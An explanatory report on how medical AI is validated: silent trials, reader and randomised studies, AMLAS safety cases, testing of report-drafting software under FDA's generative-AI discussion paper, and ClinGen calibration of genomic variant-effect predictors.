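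Rakaee and colleagues also tested DeepGEM, a model that uses frozen features. Its AUC was 0.68 at Dana-Farber, well below the roughly 0.85 in its published external tests. In Asian patients its AUC was only 0.52, although its developers had trained it on patients in China. Rakaee and colleagues see this as evidence that fine-tuning works better than using frozen features, but the two models differ in other ways, including their training data. The result in Asian patients shows that training on patients from a group doesn't guarantee accuracy for that group elsewhere.

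Subgroup tests cover only the groups recorded in the data. De Almeida and colleagues use the term "hidden stratification" for unlabelled subsets of patients in which a model performs differently. A maker can look for these subsets by having specialists review the missed cases for shared features.

### Readers with and without the device

In one reader study, 18 pathologists read 610 prostate biopsies with and without Paige Prostate, software for detecting cancer. According to *Clinical readiness of artificial intelligence in urology and andrology*, their sensitivity rose from 88.7% without the software to 96.6% with it, so the share of cancers they missed fell by about 70%. Paige Prostate predates Paige's foundation model, but the same study design works for any assistive device.

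A hospital can then introduce the software cautiously. *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* describes how three NHS sites did this with Paige Prostate. In the middle phases, pathologists wrote and locked their own report before seeing the software's result, then resolved any disagreement before signing off the case. Pathologists used AI assistance in 1,049 of the study's 1,613 cases.

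Locking the pathologist's report before showing the software's answer protects patients from a careless reading and records every change of mind. But it can't be used to measure how much pathologists would rely on the software if they saw its answer first, as busy departments may prefer. A maker that intends the device to be used that way has to test that use.

### Silent trials

A silent trial runs the device on live patient data while hiding its output from those giving care. It can reveal faults that tests on stored scans miss, as a team at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children found with a kidney ultrasound model. The model, which was not built on a foundation model, predicted which infants with swollen kidneys would need surgery for a blockage.

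*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) reports that the model's AUC fell from 0.90 on stored images to 0.50 in the silent trial, no better than chance. The model was flagging every kidney. The team first suspected that the AUC had dropped because the new patients were younger and had blockages on a different side, but adjusting for age and side raised it only to 0.51. The drop was largely due to the file format. The training images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and saving the new images as JPEGs raised the AUC to 0.85. After retraining, the model reached 0.91 in a second silent trial.

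Hospitals can catch some installation faults even earlier, before the silent trial begins. The developers of PACS-AI, an open platform for running imaging models in hospitals, are adding ten benchmark examinations to each model they ship, so staff can check that the local copy gives the same answers as the original (*Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform*, 2026).

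EAGLE's silent trial ran at Memorial Sloan Kettering from May to August 2024. EAGLE was meant to reduce the number of rapid genetic tests, which use up tissue needed for full sequencing. Samples with very low scores would count as negative and those with very high scores as positive, so only the samples in between would get the rapid test. Positive cases would still need sequencing before targeted treatment.

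The team chose three pairs of cut-offs on earlier samples and applied them unchanged to 197 new samples from original lung tumours. The AUC was 0.890.

| Cut-offs | Rapid tests avoided in earlier samples | Rapid tests avoided in the silent trial | Negative predictive value in the silent trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 25% | 18% | 97.1% |
| Middle | 39% | 37% | 97.0% |
| Loose | 43% | 43% | 96.3% |

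The rapid test alone had a negative predictive value of 95.4% in 1,685 earlier patients. Campanella and colleagues conclude that the EAGLE workflow is no worse than this. They are probably right for this hospital, but the confidence interval for the workflow's negative predictive value at the loose cut-offs runs from 93.0% to 99.2%, so a small drop is possible. The published table repeats the negative predictive value's interval for the positive predictive value, so the uncertainty in the positive results is unclear. At the strict cut-offs, for example, the table lists a positive predictive value of 100% with an interval that stops at 99.3%.

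In the trial, EAGLE typically returned a result 44 minutes after the laboratory logged the sample, compared with about 49 hours for the rapid test and 18 days for sequencing. The trial used slides made at diagnosis, whereas EAGLE's training slides came from deeper in each tissue block, after the laboratory had cut its sequencing samples.

All the patients came from the hospital that had supplied the training slides, so the trial can't show how EAGLE would perform elsewhere. Trials at other hospitals have begun. In *STEP*, Campanella, Croken and colleagues (2026) describe software for running silent trials, which they have set up for EAGLE at Memorial Sloan Kettering, Mount Sinai and the Technical University of Munich. They report no accuracy results yet. They also cite a review that found 75 silent evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries. They say EAGLE's was the only silent evaluation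 they knew of for a model that reads routine stained slides.

There is no formal guidance on how to run a silent trial, and reporting varies widely, according to *Clinical AI Beyond Development*. A buyer should therefore ask how long the trial lasted, which cases it excluded, and whether the maker changed the cut-offs afterwards.

### Prospective and randomised studies

A silent trial can't show whether a device changes doctors' decisions or helps patients, because doctors don't see its output. A further study is most justified when the device acts without a doctor, or when its benefit depends on what the hospital does after the device flags a problem. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* (Hekler and Buettner, 2026) gives the example of Google's diabetic eye screening system, which was highly accurate in validation but then ran into problems with image quality, internet connections and clinic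 routines.

Triage software falls into the second group, and a large British trial shows what accuracy tests can miss. In LungIMPACT, five NHS trusts used AI to move suspicious chest X-rays to the front of the reporting queue. The researchers randomised which days the reordering was on, but the AI's findings were available every day. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) analysed 93,326 X-rays.

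| Median time from chest X-ray | Reordering off | Reordering on |
|---|---|---|
| To the radiology report | 47 hours | 34 hours |
| To a CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| To a lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |

Reports came sooner, but patients did not get CT scans or diagnoses significantly sooner. Woznitza and colleagues think the hospitals lacked the capacity to act on the faster reports, and they advise against using reordering for this purpose. A different type of model would have faced the same bottleneck. Triage may still help in an emergency department, where a surgeon can act within the hour. A maker that claims this benefit can test it the same way, by switching alerts on and off.

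EyeFM, a foundation model that helps ophthalmologists diagnose retinal disease and write reports, has been tested in a randomised trial. It was trained on 14.5 million eye images of five types, paired with clinical text. Before the trial, 44 ophthalmologists from six countries detected more disease in a reader study when they used EyeFM. Wu and colleagues published the trial in 2025, and *The rise of multimodal foundation models in medicine and ophthalmology* (Ashraf, Adams and colleagues, 2026) summarises it.

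The trial took place at one screening centre in China, with 668 patients. The researchers randomly assigned 16 ophthalmologists to work with or without EyeFM, and a panel of experts determined the correct diagnoses. Doctors using EyeFM made the right diagnosis in 92.2% of cases, compared with 75.4% for doctors without it. More patients in the EyeFM group followed advice on managing their condition (70.1% against 49.1%) and on seeing a specialist (33.7% against 20.2%).

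The trial's 668 patients provide less information than 668 unrelated patients would, because each doctor saw about 42 of them. If a few especially good doctors ended up in one group, all their patients would raise that group's score. Assuming a modest correlation of 0.05 between patients of the same doctor, the trial provides about as much information as 220 unrelated patients would. The gap of 16.8 points would then have a margin of error of nearly 10 points, so the improvement is still convincing but its size is uncertain.

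Doctors who already get more than 75% of diagnoses right would have less to gain. Ashraf and colleagues also point out that the trial didn't measure long-term eyesight, and that most participants were middle-aged people from one population. Even so, EyeFM has better evidence than most cleared imaging devices, because the trial tested whether doctors did better with the model.

### Joining the results into a safety case

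Once a hospital has accuracy tables, a reader study and perhaps a silent trial, someone has to decide whether they show that the product is safe. A safety case sets out that reasoning. Hawkins and colleagues adopt a definition of it as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that "a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment".

Their method, AMLAS, comes from the University of York and covers the machine-learning part of a system. It has six stages, shown here for the invented head CT product:

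1. **Scoping.** The maker describes the device and its setting, and identifies which hazards the model has to control.
2. **Safety requirements.** It turns these into measurable targets, such as flagging at least 90% of bleeds.
3. **Data.** It specifies what the training and test scans must contain, including scanner types and patient groups, and checks that they do.
4. **Learning.** It records how it built the model and why it made those choices.
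5. **Verification.** It tests the model against each target on data kept apart from development.
6. **Deployment.** It installs the model in the full system and tests it there.

If a device does badly at any stage, its maker may have to return to an earlier one. The targets also depend on the safeguards around the model. If the hospital guarantees that a radiologist reads every head CT within an hour, a bleed the model misses does less harm, so the model's sensitivity matters less than it would if there were no limit on the wait.

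The overall claim for this product might be that using it to reorder adult head CT scans, at hospitals with the listed scanners, doesn't put patients at unacceptable risk. The table breaks that claim into smaller ones, with invented targets.

| Claim | Evidence | Does it depend on unknown pretraining data? |
|---|---|---|
| The hazard list is complete | ISO 14971 file, reviewed by outside radiologists | Partly: the maker may not think of faults that come from data it has never seen |
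| The device flags at least 90% of bleeds | Sealed test at outside hospitals | Yes, unless the test patients are known to be absent from the pretraining data |
| This holds for each scanner and patient group | Subgroup results | Yes, for groups with few test cases |
| A second AI product catches some of the misses | A test of both products on the same patients | Yes, until someone runs that test, because both encoders may have learned from the same data |
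| A radiologist reads every unflagged scan within an hour | Waiting-time records | No |
| Alerts reach the right person within five minutes | Silent trial | No |
| Radiologists read unflagged scans as carefully as before | Reader study, then a prospective study | No |

AMLAS does not address pretraining separately. Hawkins and colleagues published it in February 2021, before the term "foundation model" existed, and wrote it mainly for models trained on labelled data. Makers who follow it have to show that their data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. A company that downloads a pretrained encoder can show this for its fine-tuning scans, but often not for the pretraining scans, which determined most of the weights.

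Testing can partly make up for not knowing what the pretraining data contained. If the device flags 95% of 203 bleeds in patients the encoder has never seen, the 90% target is well supported regardless of that data. Test results are less certain for small groups. If a test includes 30 bleeds in patients under 40 and the device flags all of them, the true miss rate could still be about 10%. Knowing that the pretraining data included many young patients would be mildly reassuring. Without that knowledge, the maker should state the gap as an assumption or collect more cases.

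### Can a safety case become paperwork?

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a car's emergency braking system and reports that the method produces 34 pieces of evidence. A company could produce all 34 without making its device any safer. The company also writes the safety argument for a product it wants to sell, so it has an incentive to look only for evidence that supports the conclusion.

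This has happened in other industries. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that its safety case had become a box-ticking exercise, done on the assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway.

Supporters of safety cases usually argue that one can be useful if a bad result could overturn it. That means setting targets before testing, having someone independent of the maker review the argument, and reopening it when new evidence arrives. For example, the braking system's safety case includes a monitor that detects images unlike the system's training data, and *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) cites it as a way to connect a safety argument to what happens in use.

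*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an NHS evaluation that began with a silent trial. The team used the results to choose the software's settings as well as to prepare a safety case under DCB0160, an NHS standard for organisations that introduce health software. This only partly answers the objection, because none of these works shows that products with safety cases harm fewer patients.

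## How can a device that writes free text be tested?

Software that drafts a radiology report can make several kinds of error in one paragraph, and sensitivity and specificity capture only some of them. Radiologists can grade whole reports instead, but they often disagree about which errors matter. No report-drafting product appears to have US clearance as of December 2026, and FDA is still working out how companies should test one.

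### What can go wrong in a report

Suppose a chest X-ray shows a collapsed right lung and a small nodule. The device's draft report describes a collapsed left lung, leaves out the nodule and mentions a feeding tube that isn't there. A tester who checks only whether the draft mentions a collapsed lung would mark it correct. But as *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity* points out, confusing left and right could lead a doctor to treat the wrong side of the chest.

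A maker can still calculate sensitivity and specificity for each finding on a fixed list. That misses the invented feeding tube if tubes aren't on the list, and no list covers everything a report might wrongly mention. Testers therefore also count errors by type. *RadMatch* (2026), a method for scoring generated reports, uses categories like these (the examples are invented):

| Error | Example in a draft chest X-ray report |
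|---|---|
| Omission | Leaves out a nodule |
| Invention, or "hallucination" | Describes a feeding tube that isn't there |
| Wrong location | Puts a collapsed lung on the left instead of the right |
| Wrong severity | Calls a large build-up of fluid "small" |
| Wrong certainty | States a doubtful shadow as definite pneumonia |
| Wrong comparison | Says a nodule has grown when it hasn't |
| Wrong measurement | Gives 4 mm for a 14 mm nodule |

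The total number of errors is a poor guide to harm. The RadMatch study planted errors in reports, all meant to be clinically significant, and four radiologists marked the errors they found. They logged 1,582 errors but rated only 29% as significant. They rated 71% of the invented findings as not significant, since an extra finding is often harmless. Chest reports had fewer errors than abdominal ones (741 against 841), but more of them were significant (262 against 198).

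Radiologists need a definition of "significant" to grade reports consistently. *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025) counts an error as clinically significant if the clinician needs to know about it and it could affect safety or care. Other errors still need correcting before the report is acceptable. Even with shared definitions, graders may disagree. In *TransXplainRRG* (2026), two radiologists rated the risk posed by generated reports and agreed only moderately, with a weighted kappa of 0.446 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A maker could therefore get a noticeably different error rate by hiring different graders.

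Researchers can avoid human graders by measuring how closely a draft's wording matches the original report, but this can mislead. "There is a pneumothorax" and "There is no pneumothorax" differ by one word and have opposite meanings.

The same image may also produce different reports. FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) notes that makers may intend such products to give variable outputs for the same input. Suppose the software mentions a particular nodule in nine runs out of ten. A tester who ran it once would probably see no problem. Five runs would have only a 41% chance of showing an omission, and it would take 29 runs to raise that chance to 95%. Makers can reduce the variation by having the software always choose the most probable next word, but a slightly different crop of the X-ray might still change the text.

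### How AI drafts compare with radiologists' reports

*Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* summarises the largest comparison, a study of AI-written chest X-ray reports in which readers made 8,580 ratings of each kind of report.

| Share of ratings | AI reports | Radiologists' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 70.5% | 73.3% |
| Missed finding | 18.5% | 17.8% |
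| False finding | 11.3% | 9.7% |

The AI did slightly worse on all three measures. Several readers rated the same reports, so the study contains less information than 8,580 independent ratings would. The 11.3% figure is also doubtful, because the count printed beside it (1,527) corresponds to 17.8%. That count is probably a misprint, since it is identical to the one for radiologists' missed findings.

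Readers rejected the radiologists' reports more than a quarter of the time, so a rule that drafts must contain no errors would hold software to a standard that radiologists don't meet. The same review describes another study in which at least half of the raters judged the AI report equal to or better than the clinician's in 77.7% of cases from one collection and 56.1% from another. Both the AI and the clinicians' reports contained clinically significant errors.

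The share of drafts counted as correct depends heavily on how "correct" is defined. In *CPVB-RG* (2026), a smaller evaluation, three radiologists assessed 135 drafts and judged 89.6% "overall correct", which included drafts with minor omissions. Only 60.7% were completely correct. The 10.4% not judged overall correct contained false statements, missed important findings, or both. With 135 drafts, the true share of these could be from about 6% to 17%. The team chose cases to cover 14 types of finding, so the rate on a hospital's ordinary X-rays could differ.

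These studies rely on people reading X-rays, so a nodule that everyone overlooks isn't counted as an error. *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) can catch more of these errors because it used emergency patients who had a CT scan on the same day as the X-ray. Three chest radiologists graded reports from five models and from radiologists, in random order and without knowing who or what had written them.

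In practice a radiologist would edit the draft, so the signed report matters more. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues studied 11,980 X-rays that radiologists at Northwestern University read with AI drafts during normal care (*Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, 2025). Documentation became 15.5% more efficient, and graders found no change in accuracy. These results are encouraging, but the study wasn't randomised, and an average can hide a few serious errors that a radiologist would have avoided without the draft.

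### Breakthrough designation is not clearance

At least three companies have FDA designations for software that drafts reports: Aidoc, Harrison.ai and, according to MedTech Dive, a subsidiary of the radiology group Radiology Partners. Aidoc's First Read, designated in June 2026, writes preliminary chest X-ray reports and is meant to cover more than 100 findings (Reuter, 2026, *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*). It extends Aidoc's foundation model, CARE, according to *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (Imaging Technology News, 2026). Harrison.ai announced its designation on 27 November. Its software also uses the patient's history and earlier images and reports.

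A Breakthrough Device designation gives a company more contact with FDA and priority review of its later submissions. To qualify, a device must offer more effective diagnosis or treatment of a life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating condition, and meet one of several further criteria. The company can request designation at any time before it applies for marketing authorisation, so the main tests may not have been done yet. FDA's *Breakthrough Devices Program* lists 1,320 designations and 210 marketing authorisations (16%) by 30 June 2026. That share should rise, since some designated devices are still in development.

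Breakthrough designation doesn't ensure stronger evidence by the time a device is authorised, either. Aidoc's device K252970 is on FDA's list of authorised Breakthrough devices, and its published accuracy evidence came entirely from stored scans.

*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) reports that showing radiologists a draft cut reporting time by 49% in a pilot study. The company also reports that, on average across 14 urgent or important findings, the draft included 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed. A hospital would also need to know how often the draft omitted something the radiologist had found, and how often it included something invented. The company describes the product as investigational and not cleared.

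### Has FDA cleared any generative device?

Sources disagree on whether FDA has authorised a device that uses generative AI. In December 2025, FDA cleared UpDoc (K253281), an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* reports that the company calls it the first FDA-cleared medical software to use "patient-facing large language models". But a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive in September 2026 that FDA had not yet authorised any device enabled by generative AI.

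FDA's files on UpDoc don't mention a language model. FDA's database classes UpDoc as a drug dose calculator. The *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes a "Conversation Service" that talks to patients and a separate service for clinical functions. UpDoc's insulin instructions follow a plan set by the patient's doctor, and its dosing logic is deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same dose.

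Both statements can be true. In its 2024 paper, FDA defined a generative device as one in which generative AI is "integral to the device's output or functionality". If UpDoc's language model only handles conversation, FDA may not consider it integral. But the conversation can affect the dose, because patients can report their blood glucose by voice. If the software records 120 as 210, even a reliable calculator could give the wrong dose. The summary covers software checks and studies of whether people could use the app safely, but marks both clinical and non-clinical performance as "Not applicable".

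UpDoc generates text around a fixed calculation, so it is a poor precedent for report-drafting software, where the generated text is itself the medical result.

### FDA's two risk axes

FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper released on 18 August 2026, sets out how the agency might assess these products. It is neither guidance nor policy, and it doesn't commit FDA to any evidence standard. FDA asked 26 questions and took comments until 19 October.

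The paper proposes grading each function of a product on two axes. The first is how independently the software acts. At the lowest level it gives information, at the next it directs someone to act, then it acts under a clinician's supervision, and at the highest level it acts alone. The second axis is how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output.

Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives some of FDA's examples of risk levels. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk. Advising someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department is high risk, even though the software only provides information. When software acts on its own, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat is less risky than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

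A chest X-ray product could fall at several points on the first axis, depending on what it does with its text. The placements below are an interpretation and do not come from FDA.

| What the software does | Likely position |
|---|---|
| Lists findings for a radiologist to check and sign | Gives information |
| Adds "CT scan needed this week" | Directs action |
| Orders the CT scan unless a radiologist stops it | Acts under supervision |
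| Orders the CT scan with no radiologist involved | Acts alone |

All four versions rank high on the second axis if they cover collapsed lungs, because missing a collapsed lung can be fatal. A product limited to old, healed rib fractures would rank much lower.

Removing the word "recommend" wouldn't necessarily move a draft back to the first row. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that FDA would look at how specific and personal the output is, and that adding "talk to your doctor" may make no difference. FDA also asks how to treat tools for generalists. An emergency doctor may be less able than a radiologist to spot a mistake in a draft, so the same text could carry more risk when the emergency doctor uses it.

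### Benchmarking and clinical confirmation

FDA's proposed testing has two stages, loosely modelled on how doctors qualify. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* that FDA proposed this approach because these products may have too many possible inputs and outputs to test a representative sample.

The first stage, benchmarking, puts the finished product through a large set of standard tests outside clinical care. Testing the foundation model alone wouldn't be enough, although FDA is considering voluntary, confidential files in which upstream developers could describe their models. Innolitics lists ten elements in four groups, and the last column applies them to draft X-ray reports.

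| Group | Elements | What a tester might check |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies; staying within scope; expressing uncertainty | The draft makes a collapsed lung prominent, and the software rejects an abdominal X-ray |
| Clinical proficiency | Medical knowledge; gathering information; measurement; communication | The draft uses the earlier X-ray and gives the nodule's correct size |
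| Generalisability | Consistency; accuracy across patient groups | Repeated runs give the same findings, and accuracy is similar for men and women |
| Agentic skills | Planning and using other software safely | Relevant only if the product takes steps such as ordering scans |

The second stage, clinical confirmation, checks the product under more realistic conditions. FDA describes five methods, in rising order of rigour and patient exposure:

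1. **Retrospective evaluation** runs the product on stored data from real patients.
2. **Shadow deployment** is a silent trial.
3. **Standardised patient interactions** use trained actors, which suits a chatbot but not an X-ray product.
4. **Clinician adjudication** has clinicians judge the product's output on real cases.
5. **A prospective study** follows new patients, sometimes with randomisation.

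Riskier products would need more testing, but not all of them would need a prospective study. When a device drafts reports for radiologists to sign, only a study in which radiologists use the drafts can show how many errors remain in the signed reports.

FDA suggests comparing a product with the consensus of an expert panel or with a "median clinician", according to DHInsights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026). The test could assess the software alone or a clinician using it. These choices could decide the result. Matching the median radiologist is much easier than matching a panel, and by definition up to half of radiologists are better than the median.

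### Objections to the proposal

The discussion paper acknowledges that public benchmarks have weaknesses. Test cases can leak into pretraining data, as they can for image encoders. Benchmarks also saturate, meaning that most products score too highly for the test to distinguish between them. If two products score 98% and 99% on 500 questions, the difference is within the margin of error, though one may be making twice as many mistakes as the other. A shared exam would let reviewers compare products, which is why Innolitics likes the idea, but it would also give every developer the same target to train towards, so someone would have to keep the questions secret and replace them regularly.

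A more basic unanswered question is how a maker should set its acceptance criteria. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) argues that they should come from the product's design requirements, and that FDA doesn't discuss how to write those requirements for software whose output varies. Lenz thinks this question should come before the discussion of risk and testing. Makers of triage software can aim for 80% sensitivity, but makers of software that drafts reports have no equivalent convention.

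A maker could require drafts to contain no more clinically significant errors than radiologists' reports, within some margin. That would take a large study. Suppose 10% of radiologists' reports contain such an error, and the maker wants to rule out drafts being more than 2 percentage points worse. With an 80% chance of success if the two are equally good, the number of reports needed in each group is roughly

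$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 \times 2 \times 0.10 \times 0.90}{0.02^2} \approx 3{,}500$$

If three radiologists grade every report, they will make about 21,000 gradings in total. Comparing both reports on the same X-rays could reduce that number, but the maker would still have to justify the 2-point margin.

The cost of human grading explains the interest in using language models as graders. FDA would apply its independence requirements to them too, which implies that it might accept them. Innolitics, which sells testing services to device makers, suggests having people grade 1,000 reports and using those grades to train a model that grades the rest. *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors* (Akinci D'Antonoli, Adams and colleagues, 2026), which tested the two models on radiology reports without giving them worked examples, provides some reason for caution. Both models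 are now old, and newer ones may do better, but a device maker would have to demonstrate that against human graders, who don't fully agree with each other.

Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that FDA doesn't specify how much testing each part of the risk grid requires, or how the grid relates to device Classes I to III. Formal policy could be years away. After publishing its first AI discussion paper in 2019, FDA authorised early change control plans case by case before it issued guidance on them. If that happens again, the first company to get a report-drafting product cleared may in effect set the standard for the others.

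## When does a genomic model's score count as clinical evidence?

A genomic model's score counts as clinical evidence once researchers have tested the model on variants of known effect and worked out how strongly each range of scores points towards or away from disease. Even then, current rules require laboratories to combine the score with other evidence before concluding that a variant causes disease. ClinGen, a US-funded consortium that sets standards for interpreting genes and variants, has produced thresholds that laboratories can use for ESM-1b and for AlphaMissense, a Google DeepMind model that scores changes to proteins. Its two threshold studies did not cover Evo 2, AlphaGenome or popEVE, a newer model for severe rare diseases.

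### How laboratories classify a variant

Most laboratories use the 2015 rules written by two US professional bodies, the Association for Molecular Pathology (AMP) and the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG). The British laboratory guidelines, ACGS (2024), build on these rules. Both are professional standards, and the legal status of a model's prediction is a separate question.

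The ACMG/AMP rules cover genes in which a single variant can cause disease. They define 28 types of evidence, each with a code, as Laner explains in *The ACMG/AMP Recommendations for Variant Classification* (2026). PP3 is for computer predictions that a variant is harmful, and BP4 is for predictions that it is harmless. Many laboratories now turn the codes into points: 1 for supporting evidence, 2 for moderate, 4 for strong and 8 for very strong. Evidence that the variant is harmless gets negative points.

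| Class | Probability that the variant causes disease | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Pathogenic | 99% or more | 10 or more |
| Likely pathogenic | 90% to 99% | 6 to 9 |
| Uncertain significance | 10% to 90% | 0 to 5 |
| Likely benign | 1% to 10% | −1 to −3 |
| Benign | Under 1% | −4 or less |

The last two rows use cut-offs from a draft revision of the rules. Under the points version of the current rules, a variant is "benign" only if its probability of being pathogenic is under 0.1%, which requires a score of −7 points or lower.

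A single point from a prediction can decide how a variant is classified. *Determining the Quality of Functional Evidence for Coding Variants in CYP1B1* (2026) lists the evidence for variants in a gene that can cause childhood glaucoma. One variant, Arg117Pro, replaces the amino acid arginine with proline at position 117 of the protein.

| Evidence for Arg117Pro | Code | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Patients have it together with a harmful variant in their other copy of the gene | PM3 | 2 |
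| A different change at the same position is harmful | PM5 | 2 |
| Computer prediction points to harm | PP3 | 1 |
| It is absent or very rare in the general population | PM2, reduced to supporting | 1 |

The total is 6, the minimum for "likely pathogenic". Without the prediction, the variant would be classified as uncertain. Tyr81Asn, a variant in the same gene, got 2 points towards harm from predictions and −4 for being too common in the population to fit the disease. Its total of −2 made it likely benign, contrary to the predictions.

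Laboratories also make arithmetic mistakes. Laner shows a variant classified as likely pathogenic from two codes supporting pathogenicity and one against it, which together are worth two points at best.

### The revised rules are still a draft

The two organisations are revising the rules with ClinGen and the College of American Pathologists. As of December 2026, they do not appear to have published the new version, v4.0. An ACMG statement from the spring, *Points to consider for the reporting of variants of uncertain significance* (Mighton, Abu-El-Haija and colleagues, 2026), calls it "upcoming". According to ClinGen's *All v4 Pilot Calculator UI News* (2026), the third phase of testing began on 14 July. ClinGen labels its v4 calculator as a tool for piloting draft standards, not for clinical use. Laboratories should therefore still be using the 2015 rules, with ClinGen's later refinements.

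The draft standards may give predictions more weight. In *Piloting the Forthcoming ACMG/AMP/CAP/ClinGen Standards for Sequence Variant Classification*, Biesecker, Harrison and colleagues gave expert laboratories 30 variants and the evidence for each. All 25 classifications of one variant were likely pathogenic, based only on predictive data, with an expected score of 8 points. The poster doesn't specify the data, which could include known harmful variants at the same position as well as a model's score. Another variant came out as likely benign on a single point of predictive data, and 42% of the people who classified it disagreed with that result.

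For 28 of the 30 variants, more than 90% of classifications agreed on whether the variant was harmful, uncertain or harmless. Everyone had the same evidence, so this agreement measures how consistently laboratories apply the draft, and the classifications could still be wrong.

### Adding up the evidence

The points are a shorthand for multiplying odds. A laboratory starts with a prior, the probability that the variant is harmful before it considers the evidence, and multiplies the prior odds by a number for each piece of evidence. The statistical version of the 2015 rules mostly uses a prior of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Strong evidence then multiplies the odds by 18.7:

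$$\frac{0.10}{0.90} \times 18.7 \approx 2.08 \qquad \frac{2.08}{1 + 2.08} \approx 0.68$$

A probability of 68% leaves the variant uncertain. Moderate evidence multiplies the odds by a further 4.33:

$$2.08 \times 4.33 \approx 9.0 \qquad \frac{9.0}{1 + 9.0} = 0.90$$

Strong plus moderate evidence, or six points, therefore just reaches the line for "likely pathogenic".

The points don't show the prior probability they assume. In a healthy person with no family history, a variant is less likely to be harmful to begin with. If the prior were 1%, the same strong and moderate evidence would give only about a 45% probability that the variant is harmful.

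A variant whose only evidence is a strong prediction has four points, which leaves it classified as uncertain. Mighton and colleagues recommend reporting uncertain variants to people with symptoms if the variant fits those symptoms, but generally not to healthy people in screening programmes. One reason for caution is that 75% to 95% of the uncertain variants that laboratories later reclassified moved towards benign.

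### Turning a raw score into a strength of evidence

A model's raw score doesn't show how likely a variant is to cause disease. An ESM-1b score is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probability the model assigns to the changed amino acid and the probability it assigns to the normal one. A score of −10.7 means that the model rates the changed amino acid about 44,000 times less probable than the normal one, yet ClinGen counts that score only as supporting evidence, the weakest level. Evolution can disfavour a change for many reasons other than a recognisable disease.

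The 2015 rules didn't specify how to convert scores. They allowed only supporting evidence from predictions, and only if several tools agreed. Pejaver, Byrne and colleagues (2022), in *Calibration of computational tools for missense variant pathogenicity classification and ClinGen recommendations*, introduced the method that ClinGen now recommends. It applies to missense variants, which swap one amino acid for another. The steps for each tool were:

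1. The researchers took 11,834 missense variants in 1,914 genes from ClinVar, a public database where laboratories share classifications. They left out common variants, uncertain or disputed ones, and any they knew the tools had trained on.
2. They sorted the variants by score. Around each score, they took a window containing at least 100 classified variants.
3. They compared how often harmful and harmless variants fell in that window.
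4. They set each threshold at the point beyond which the evidence always met the required strength, using the cautious end of the confidence interval.

Step 3 gives a likelihood ratio for each score $s$:

$$LR(s) = \frac{p(s \mid \text{harmful})}{p(s \mid \text{harmless})}$$

For example, if 3% of harmful variants and 0.5% of harmless ones score close to 0.9, such a score multiplies the odds that a variant is harmful by 6.

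Harmful variants are much more common in ClinVar than in the population, so the calibration needed a separate prior. Pejaver and colleagues estimated it at 4.41% from rare variants in gnomAD, a database of variants from hundreds of thousands of people. A lower prior requires stronger evidence to reach the same final probability.

| Strength | Points | Odds needed with a 10% prior | Odds needed in ClinGen's calibrations |
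|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 1 | 2.08 | 2.41 |
| Moderate | 2 | 4.33 | 5.79 |
| Strong | 4 | 18.7 | 33.5 |
| Very strong | 8 | 350 | 1,124 |

With either prior, strong plus moderate evidence gives about a 90% probability that a variant is pathogenic. But score cut-offs from studies with different priors aren't interchangeable. *Prediction of human missense variant effects from functional evidence* (2025) calibrated AlphaMissense and ESM-1b with a 10% prior, so a score needed less evidence behind it to count as "strong" than it would with a lower prior.

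Four of the 13 tools in the 2022 study (BayesDel, MutPred2, REVEL and VEST4) could provide strong evidence that a variant is harmful and at least moderate evidence that a variant is harmless. All four exceeded the odds required for strong evidence on 9,114 variants added to ClinVar later.

The developers' own cut-offs did much worse. CADD, a widely used tool, had a recommended cut-off of 20, but harmless variants were about six times as likely as harmful ones to score around 20. A laboratory that used this cut-off would have treated a score of 20 as evidence of harm when it was evidence that the variant was harmless.

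### AlphaMissense and ESM-1b

Bergquist, Stenton and colleagues (2025) applied the same method to AlphaMissense, ESM-1b and VARITY in *Calibration of additional computational tools expands ClinGen recommendation options for variant classification*. For comparison, this table includes REVEL, which combines the scores of several older tools.

| Evidence | Points | AlphaMissense | ESM-1b | REVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
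| Strong for harm | 4 | 0.990 or more | −24.0 or less | 0.932 or more |
| Between strong and moderate | 3 | 0.972 to 0.989 | −23.9 to −14.0 | 0.879 to 0.931 |
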